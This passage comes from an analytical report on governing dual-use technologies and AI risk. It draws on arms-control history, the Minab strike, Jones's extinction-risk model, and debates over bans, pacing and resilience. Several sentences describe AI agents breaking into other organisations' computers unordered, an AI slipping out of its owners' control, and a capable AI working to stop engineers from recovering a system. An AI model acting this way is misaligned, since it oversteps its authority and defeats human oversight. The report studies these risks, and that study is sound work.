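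Syria shows that it is much easier for inspectors to confirm that a country has destroyed what it declared than that it declared everything. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and inspectors verified the destruction of its declared stockpile by the following year. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts how President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless went on using chemical weapons. After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, inspectors visited 19 sites, including 15 suspected ones that Syria had never declared. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session* (2025) concludes that the old government had deliberately hidden important parts of the programme. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy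 of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

The Director-General's statement also lists documented uses in Iraq, Malaysia and Britain. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain has imposed sanctions on Russian scientists and laboratories over the nerve agent used there in 2018. In Ukraine, laboratories confirmed the presence of CS, a tear gas, in samples from the front line. The convention bans CS in war but allows police to use it, and members don't have to accept regular inspections of their CS stocks. Koblentz adds that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. These violations matter, but most were assassinations or attacks by a government on people who could not retaliate with chemical weapons, and no army has returned to using gas on the scale of 1915 to 1918.

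### Biology

Biologists restricted some of their own research before governments did. In 1974 a group of them called for a pause in certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that matched the risk, such as sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The participants recommended postponing the most dangerous experiments.

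The pause held, partly because few laboratories could do the work and many relied on public funders, who could attach rules to their grants. The research later produced human insulin and several vaccines, and has caused no known epidemic. But Asilomar dealt with accidents by scientists who wanted to be careful, and the organisers left biological weapons off the agenda.

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force a month later. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then greatly expanded its own programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at an enterprise that supposedly made civilian medicines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the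 scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives three reasons why verification has failed in biology: private companies as well as governments do the research, the ability to do it has spread around the world, and most of the equipment has peaceful uses. The United States rejected a draft inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing commercial and defence secrets. Members are still negotiating. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August 2026 session they had five negotiating days left to finish recommendations on verification and six other subjects for a conference in 2027.

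The cult Aum Shinrikyo tried biological weapons before it turned to sarin. From 1990 it sprayed what it hoped was botulinum toxin from vehicles, and in 1993 it released anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. The anthrax was a strain used in animal vaccines, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Even the sarin attack of March 1995 was crude. Five members used sharpened umbrellas to puncture bags of impure sarin on underground trains. The attack killed 14 people, and an effective spray could have killed many more. These failures show how difficult it was to make a weapon work in the 1990s, but they are weaker evidence about attackers who have expert advice on what went wrong.

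Biological weapons have caused the most recorded deaths in China, where Japanese forces spread plague and other diseases during the Second World War. Historians' estimates of the death toll range from thousands to hundreds of thousands. By comparison, a 2024 study led by the World Health Organization estimated that vaccines had saved 154 million lives in 50 years. Including laboratory accidents could change this comparison, because COVID-19 killed millions of people and investigators have not settled whether it came from an animal market or a laboratory.

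### Encryption

Encryption requires only mathematics and a computer. Governments had most of the expertise until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish strong methods. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. In the early 1990s, American companies could freely export only products with short keys, usually 40 bits. A computer that tests a billion keys a second can try every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes, but would take about 10²² years to try every 128-bit key.

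US export controls did not keep strong encryption in the country. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years before dropping the case. His supporters printed the source code as a book, which could legally be exported, and volunteers overseas scanned it. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. The government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

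The policy delayed the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, which probably helped American intelligence agencies for a few years. The policy also left weaknesses. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export keys.

Encryption has benefited banks, online shops, billions of users of messaging apps, and dissidents whose governments want to read their messages. It has also helped criminals such as ransomware gangs, which encrypt their victims' files and demand payment for the key. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid about $1.1 billion in 2023. That figure excludes losses from disruption and the harm done when police cannot read encrypted evidence. The overall balance still looks clearly positive, because encryption mainly protects the people who use it and cannot break into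 anything by itself.

### Why did some restrictions work?

The four cases broadly fit Scharre and Lamberth's conclusion, from a study of many more weapons, that arms control depends on whether states want it and whether it is feasible. States want it more when a weapon seems horrible and has little military value. It is more feasible when the rule is clear, states can check each other's compliance, and few states have to agree.

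| | Scarce input | Visible facilities | Suppliers | Military value | What restriction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Usually | Few | Very high | Slow spread, but little disarmament |
| Chemical weapons | None | Sometimes | Many | Limited | Destruction of declared stocks, some cheating |
| Biological weapons | None | Rarely | Many | Limited | Little open use, large secret programme |
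| Encryption | None | No | Many | High | A few years' delay |

Scarce materials slowed the spread of nuclear weapons even though many states wanted them. Poison gas did not depend on scarce materials, but most armies could do without it. Encryption was easy to copy and very useful, and attempts to restrict it failed. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, particularly since some of the conditions occur together. Nuclear facilities, for example, are visible largely because the material is so hard to make.

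The wording of an agreement also matters. States have kept to bans on whole categories of weapon, such as lasers designed to blind people permanently, more often than to rules that sometimes allowed a weapon's use. Attempts to limit submarines and bombers to certain targets collapsed in wartime. Scharre and Lamberth find that an agreement's legal status made little difference. Countries have broken binding treaties, while an informal group founded in 1985 has restricted exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons.

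CSIS's *Do Weapons Prohibitions Work?* credits treaties more, arguing that members destroyed their biological and chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions because the bans legally required it. But states are most likely to join bans on weapons they no longer want. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, while the Soviet Union joined the convention and built more. A treaty may still help by setting a deadline and giving inspectors access.

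### How does AI compare?

Training the most powerful AI resembles making nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that AI chips, like plutonium and enriched uranium, are expensive, countable and come from only a few producers. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports the researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that checking compliance with an AI agreement could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear agreements, if governments focus on chips and prepare the technical methods in advance.

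The comparison has important weaknesses. Physics sets the minimum amount of plutonium a bomb needs, whereas the computing needed for a given level of AI keeps falling. A bomb also uses up its plutonium, but chips can train one model after another. Governments began restricting nuclear technology before much of the economy relied on it. BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* notes that few sites had nuclear technology between 1943 and 1951, while companies around the world already use AI.

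Once a developer has published a model, AI resembles encryption because anyone can copy it at almost no cost and no inspector can count the copies. Unlike a state that gives away plutonium, a developer that gives away a model still has it. The failure to contain encryption turned out well because encryption is mainly defensive. People can use AI to attack as well as defend, so failing to contain it could have much worse results.

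Governments have tried to control ideas and software directly, with little success. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) mentions two precedents. One is the American doctrine that information about nuclear weapon design is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after others published similar information. The other is a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, to add "intrusion software" to its control list. Security researchers objected that the wording would also cover tools they used to find and report flaws, and members narrowed it in 2017.

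The success against gas may be hard to repeat, because AI is much more useful to armies. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that military and commercial competition both drive AI, and that either would keep it going even if an agreement ended the other. It also rates AI's civilian and military uses as inseparable. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" in war with a pledge of no industrialisation in the late nineteenth century. They think bans on particular uses have a better chance, as when states banned gas but kept the chemical industry. But a rule about use doesn't prevent a terrorist from obtaining the technology.

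Dangerous work can be concealed in AI, as it can in biology. A laboratory that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a data centre that trains a medical model can also train a dangerous one. The Soviet biological weapons programme needed so many people that one of them eventually defected. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, especially if AI did much of the work, so there would be fewer potential informants.

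The history of the four older technologies is a better guide to misuse of AI than to loss of control. None of them can form a plan. A virus spreads without help, but it doesn't look for a way round a quarantine. AI agents have already broken into another organisation's computers without anyone ordering them to. The restraints on gas worked because people feared retaliation or punishment. Such restraints can still influence an AI's owners, but we have no reason to expect them to work on an AI that its owners no longer control.

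### Eighty-one years without a nuclear attack

The absence of nuclear attacks since 1945 is weaker evidence that humanity can manage dangerous technology than people often assume. If attacks occur at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of none in 81 years is e^(−81λ), which falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 0.037. At 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore rules out only risks above about 3.7 per cent a year.

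| Annual risk | Chance of no attack in 81 years | Chance of an attack in the next 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 5% |
| 1% | 44% | 39% |
| 3.7% | 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 99% |

The record is only about twice as likely under a risk of 0.1 per cent as under one of 1 per cent (92 ÷ 44 ≈ 2.1). Someone who first thought the two risks equally likely should still give the higher one about one chance in three. The risk has also changed over time. It was probably higher in October 1962 than in 1995, so even a good estimate of the past average may not apply to the next decade.

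People can also only ever observe a history in which no disaster has killed everyone. If 1,000 planets each had a 1 per cent chance a year of such a disaster, about 443 would still have inhabitants after 81 years, and all of those inhabitants would see a record with no such disaster. If the annual risk were 0.1 per cent, about 922 planets would still have inhabitants, who would see the same record. Philosophers disagree about how far people should correct for this effect, since being alive may itself be some evidence for the lower risk. The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave most people alive. If a bomb had destroyed one city in 1983, many people would have been left to record it.

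Close calls can provide more evidence about the risk, because survivors can count them. In 2014 the British institute Chatham House described 13 cases between 1962 and 2002 in which nuclear weapons were nearly used. If each had a 1 in 50 chance of leading to an attack, the chance of at least one attack was 23 per cent (1 − 0.98¹³ ≈ 0.23). At 1 in 1,000 each, it was 1.3 per cent. Nobody can reliably estimate these probabilities. Pessimists think luck prevented an attack, while optimists think the cases prove that safeguards work, since somebody stopped the process every time. Petrov's superiors might well have recognised the false alarm without him.

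### What the averages leave out

At first look, the four cases suggest that the benefits of a dual-use technology can outweigh its misuse. Fertiliser feeds billions of people, while gas killed about 90,000 in the war where it was used most. Vaccines have saved far more people than biological weapons have killed, and encryption protects far more people than it harms. Nuclear power has prevented more deaths than the two atomic bombs caused. Societies also kept much of the benefit while limiting the harm, and several frightening predictions, including Kennedy's, did not come true. On this reading, anyone who expects harmful uses of AI to outweigh beneficial ones needs to explain why AI should be different.

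On the other reading, these figures are correct but don't settle the matter, because they omit the worst outcomes, which have not happened. Kharecha and Hansen's estimate implies that nuclear power saved about 47,000 lives a year. If a nuclear war would kill a billion people, an annual risk of 1 in 21,000 would cancel that benefit. At an annual risk of 1 in 200, the expected deaths would be about a hundred times the lives saved, yet there would still have been a 67 per cent chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war, as the world has.

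That comparison is unfair to nuclear power, since closing every reactor would not abolish nuclear weapons. But it shows that the historical record isn't enough to distinguish a technology that is well worth having from one whose expected harm is a hundred times its benefit. The record is a better guide to common harms such as fraud, which happen often enough to count.

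## Should AI be built if control and net benefit are both uncertain?

We can't tell from the history of older technologies whether AI is worth its risks. Governments and companies therefore have to decide what to do without knowing whether people can control AI or whether it will do more good than harm. Some people want to ban the most advanced systems, some want to slow their development, and others want to prepare society for them. They disagree partly about those two questions and partly about how to add up benefits and harms.

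### Adding up benefits and harms

Suppose AI finds a drug that saves 100,000 lives a year, and that chemists working without AI would have found it three years later. AI's contribution is about 300,000 lives, however long doctors go on prescribing the drug. Harms should be counted the same way. If a fraudster who uses AI would have cheated half of the victims by telephone anyway, only the other half count as harm from AI.

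Benefits and harms also arrive at different times. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) points out that clinical trials for new drugs take years because of regulation and safety risks. A fraud, however, can succeed on the day someone thinks of it. A count of the effects of today's models will therefore include much of the fraud but very little of the medicine. It will also omit rare catastrophes that have not happened, so it could either understate or overstate AI's net benefit.

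People disagree even about which uses are harmful, and better data would not resolve this disagreement. A government that uses AI to choose military targets counts a successful strike as a benefit, while the country it attacks counts it as a harm.

### The strike in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children, while other counts range up to 180 deaths. American forces were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence and helps officers select targets. With its help, they and their Israeli allies struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month.

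By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so accounts of AI's role rest on leaks and opinions:

- American officials told several news organisations that the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.
- The Pentagon's review also blamed cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, according to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026).
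- Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, while the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) gives both accounts.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).
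- Amodei, whose company's model Claude was part of the targeting platform, said he did not know what role it had played (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*).
- Baker (2026), in *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing*, argues that chatbots had nothing to do with the targeting and that people's choices over many years led to the strike.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Baker is writing about language models, while the officials' complaint covers the whole targeting system. Maven may have recommended the site and an officer may then have approved it. Both could have relied on the same outdated record. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) explains that the site had changed but the military's intelligence file had not been updated.

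A person working from that file without AI might have made the same mistake, but AI lets people strike more targets, so they can make more such mistakes. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 20 teams had split the checking and worked around the clock, each would have had less than half an hour per target. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that such short reviews make meaningful human control harder and mistakes certain. An AI that halved the rate of mistakes but led to five times as many strikes would still result in two and a half times as many mistaken ones.

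The case is not a clear example of either pessimistic claim. Nobody has suggested that Maven acted against its operators' orders, so the strike was not a loss of control in the usual sense. Whether it was misuse depends on one's view of the war, since the operators deliberately used AI to kill people but apparently did not intend to kill schoolchildren. A United Nations mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

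The American military responded by tightening its procedures and using more AI to check its intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The AI checks could prevent a similar mistake if they compare old files with recent images. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that checking the results afterwards matters most. He added that armed forces rarely ask for tools that protect civilians, so they don't get them.

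### How much extinction risk is faster growth worth?

Even people who agree about what counts as a benefit have to decide how much risk to accept for it. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; final journal version 2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones studies this decision with an economic model in which AI makes people much richer but may kill everyone. He wanted to find out which assumptions matter most and did not expect to calculate an exact answer.

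In Jones's simplest model, a society chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. Consumption per person starts at c₀ and grows to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). Jones sets the growth rate, g, at 10 per cent a year. He tries 1 and 2 per cent for the yearly risk of extinction, δ, and says he made these figures up.

To compare growth with death, he measures the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Economists usually estimate that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, and average consumption there is about $40,000 a year, so this value, v, is about 6. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as δ × v is less than g. At a 1 per cent risk, the expected loss is 6 per cent of a year's consumption and the gain is 10 per cent, so the society should start. At a 2 per cent risk, the expected loss is 12 per cent, so it should never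 start.

As people get richer, life becomes more valuable compared with extra consumption, so v rises. At a 1 per cent risk, the society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on the utility function, which describes how well off people are at each level of consumption:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The number γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Being dead has a utility of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. Consumption today is set to 1.

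If γ is 1, v equals 6 + log c. It reaches 10 when log c is 4, which means people consume about 55 times as much as today. Getting there takes 40 years and involves a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1 and reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 per cent higher than today. In that case, the society should stop after four and a half years, having taken a 4 per cent risk. The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on a single assumption about how much people value extra wealth.

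### Infinite wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk. If the society adopts AI, there is some chance that everyone dies at once. Otherwise, depending on the case, growth rises from 2 to 10 per cent a year or consumption becomes infinite immediately. In some cases AI also cuts the death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in each case.

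| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds little to welfare when γ is 2 or 3. At γ = 2, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so no amount of wealth could make a year of life more than one-sixth better. Ordinary growth would gradually provide much of that improvement anyway. Longer lives add far more because an extra year does not lose its value as people get richer.

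Putting more weight on future generations lowers the acceptable risk of extinction if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but raises it if AI does. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if lives stay the same length, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If AI doubles life expectancy, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 per cent, because future people would also live longer.

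Few people would accept a nine-in-ten chance of extinction for a chance to live to 200. The result depends on adding up utility across everyone who will ever live, so someone who rejects that method can reject the result. Jones also concedes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people consider extinction much worse. If they are right, the acceptable risks are lower than those in the table.

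### Waiting and spending on safety

The table compares using AI now with never using it, but a society could also wait. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent today but would fall to 2 per cent after ten years of safety research. With γ = 2 and longer lives, both risks are well below the limit of 29 per cent, so using AI at either time would be better than never using it, but waiting might still be better than using it now.

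Jones mentions this omission himself. In an online post, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, Tom Houlden extended the model to consider pauses. In 2025 he reported that his code had contained an error and that, once it was corrected, some pause was the best policy under certain assumptions.

Jones also left out spending on safety. He drew on a later paper about it, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, for his 2025 talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. If a life is worth $10 million, as American estimates suggest, then removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, or two and a half years of average consumption. The paper compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, in which the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output to reduce a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of national income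 a year on reducing AI risk can be justified even if future generations are given no weight.

People also have different stakes in this choice. Jones points out that poor people gain more from extra consumption, so they have more reason to gamble than rich people do. In practice, a few companies and governments decide for everyone.

### Prohibition

Yampolskiy argues for partial bans, which would forbid some kinds of AI and permit the rest, including narrow systems built for one kind of task. His case depends on the claim that no superintelligence can be controlled. If no method can make one safe, further research cannot help, and the only safe policy is not to build one.

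Yampolskiy could also draw an argument from Jones's model. Longer lives account for most of the acceptable risk in the table. If narrow medical AI could double life expectancy without a superintelligence, the superintelligence would add only wealth. With γ = 2, the highest acceptable risk would then fall from 30 per cent to about 6 per cent, even if the wealth were infinite. The argument fails if the hardest medical problems require a general system, and nobody knows whether they do.

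Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a broader ban in the US Congress in September 2026. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law, would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason magazine, 2026) objects that the bill would cover existing systems.

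Any such law has to forbid something earlier than a finished superintelligence, because a ban on only the finished system would come too late if it were already uncontrollable. But the earlier the law applies, the greater the number of useful systems it forbids. In November Casar called for Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, which then builds still better AI. This would target the process that could produce a superintelligence, but companies already use AI for much of their ordinary programming, and a regulator would have to decide when that becomes self-improvement.

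People who think control is difficult but possible can still support a temporary ban. A permanent ban makes sense only if control is impossible or if nobody could ever confirm that it had been achieved. Either ban would have to be enforceable in every country able to build the forbidden systems. Misuse alone is a weak reason to ban superintelligence, since the fraud and cyberattacks of 2026 involved much weaker models, which the ban would leave in use.

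### Slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They did not ask for work to stop, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees build the systems, so they know more than outsiders about how quickly AI development is becoming automated.

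Anthropic's chief executive took a similar position that autumn. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed probability of disaster. He thinks developers and governments can change the odds, so they have to decide how to build AI as well as whether to build it. His objection applies to Jones's simplest model, where δ is a constant that nobody can influence.

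Amodei proposes a law with five elements:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to that of employees.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
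- The government would be able to control the pace of the most advanced work, including by blocking risky training.

He opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks that AI will bring great benefits, that people can build it safely, and that authoritarian states must not build it first.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how many lives would be lost by waiting and how much the wait lowers the risk of extinction. Suppose AI will eventually prevent five million deaths a year, and a 90-day wait delays all of that benefit by a quarter of a year. About 1.25 million people would die as a result. Extinction would kill the roughly 8.2 billion people now alive, so the wait is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least 0.015 percentage points (1.25 million ÷ 8.2 billion). That is a very small reduction, so the lives lost are a weak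 objection to a short wait that does make AI safer. But if the company does nothing with the 90 days, or a less careful rival takes the lead, those lives are lost and the risk may not fall at all.

The control claim supports slowing AI development only if present control methods are inadequate and better ones are possible. If a superintelligence can never be controlled, slowing down only postpones the disaster. The misuse claim also supports slowing down when defenders need time, for example to update hospital computers before attackers get stronger models.

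### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term means that an industry has shaped its own regulations to benefit itself. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic.

Some people who want more regulation share the suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He objects to giving Amodei so much power over the outcome. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is wrong to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

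Rules can unintentionally favour large companies. If audits cost every developer $50 million a year, a company with revenues of $50 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on them, while one with revenues of $100 million would spend half. Legislators could reduce this problem by exempting developers whose models are far from the most advanced.

A compulsory wait could help or hurt the leading company, depending on who has to wait. If every developer has to wait 90 days at each step, a company that is three months ahead keeps its lead. If only the company with the most advanced model has to wait, its rivals catch up. Critics could test Amodei's motives by asking which of these rules Anthropic supports. But a company may profit from a rule that also protects the public, as seat belt makers do when seat belts become compulsory. The charge of capture gives legislators good reason to take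 advice from people without a financial interest, but it is weak evidence that the rules would not work.

### Could safety work make an eventual failure worse?

Amodei's plan assumes that safety work reduces the danger. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that, under certain assumptions, safety work increases it. They compare AI development to a rock climber who is bound to fall, so that anyone who helps him climb higher makes the fall worse.

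Their argument has three premises:

1. Advanced AI will fail sooner or later, whatever people do.
2. The more powerful an AI is when it fails, the more harm it does.
3. Safety measures postpone the failure, and the AI becomes more powerful in the meantime.

If all three are true, safety work increases the expected harm. Suppose an AI without safeguards would soon fail and kill a thousand people, and frightened governments would then stop the technology. With safeguards, the AI would work well for twenty years, people would come to rely on it everywhere, and its eventual failure would kill a billion people, a million times as many.

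The first premise is the easiest to challenge. It is a strong form of the control claim, close to Yampolskiy's thesis that every security system eventually fails. That thesis is false if the yearly risk of failure falls quickly enough. However, a small chance of avoiding failure would not be enough in this example. If safeguards prevented failure with probability p and otherwise led to a billion deaths, they would reduce expected deaths only if p were greater than 99.9999 per cent. The threshold is this high because the example assumes that the early failure would be mild and that governments would then stop AI for good. It would be lower if governments carried on or if the early failure were worse. If that failure killed 100 million people, for example, p would need to exceed only about 90 per cent.

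Cappelen and colleagues also consider the reply that people can limit the harm from a failure. The third premise applies best to techniques that make an AI seem reliable enough to put in charge of more things. It does not apply to a working off switch, limits on what an AI can reach, or a rule against building more powerful systems. These measures limit the harm from a failure, as staying near the ground or using a rope would for the climber in the example.

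People can learn from early failures, as they did from the small incidents of 2026. Safety measures that hid all such failures would prevent this, which is a reason to publish incidents and near misses. But the chance to learn does not justify leaving a system unsafe, because nobody can guarantee that an accident will be small.

### Building defences first

Supporters of differential technological development, one of Bostrom's remedies, want protective technologies to arrive before dangerous ones and care less about the overall pace. Suppose a new capability creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, and a defence would cut that to 0.1 per cent. If the defence arrives five years after the capability, the risk over those five years is 4.9 per cent, compared with 0.5 per cent if the defence is ready beforehand.

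Some of this work has begun. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026). The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, wants a strategy for automated AI research that speeds up AI's defensive and commercial uses. It also asks Congress to give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year, about a third of one per cent of the foundation's commitment.

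This approach depends mainly on the misuse claim. Its supporters need only believe that some people will attack and that defences can be ready in time. Better air filters and faster vaccine production would be useful even if every AI system always obeyed its owner.

Many technologies, such as programs that find software flaws, help both attackers and defenders. Funders can more safely support things of little use to an attacker, such as protective equipment, methods for installing updates quickly, and stores of medicine. These defences might fail against a superintelligence that people cannot control, because it could look for weaknesses that nobody had prepared for.

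### Resilience without assuming superintelligence

Kapoor and colleagues recommend preparing society for advanced AI without assuming that it will become a superintelligence that overrides every human institution. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI is "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, so it could still have enormous effects. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organisation to develop this approach.

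They accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects more than how fast the technology improves. They criticise those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including some who want to slow AI for that reason. They also criticise people who want to protect existing institutions from any change, citing resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, they would ask how to make drug trials faster instead of assuming either that AI will cure everything soon or that trials must always take as long as they do now.

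They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they see a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

They want many kinds of defence besides alignment, because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They consider resilience the most neglected of these defences. A resilient society can absorb a failure and recover from it, for instance because its hospitals have practised working without computers. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that in the United States the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and water, is growing faster than the ability to guard against its risks.

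The case for resilience depends on the misuse claim, read as a claim about expected harm, and on the claim that the spread of advanced AI cannot be controlled. It does not depend on whether a superintelligence is controllable, so people who disagree about that can support the same measures.

The institutional bottlenecks that Kapoor and colleagues describe may delay AI's benefits more than its harms. A hospital has to wait for regulators before it can use a new drug, but a criminal needs nobody's approval to use a new attack. Resilience also depends on people surviving the first failure and being free to recover from it. Engineers can run a power station by hand after its AI breaks down, but they may not be able to if a more capable AI is working to stop them.
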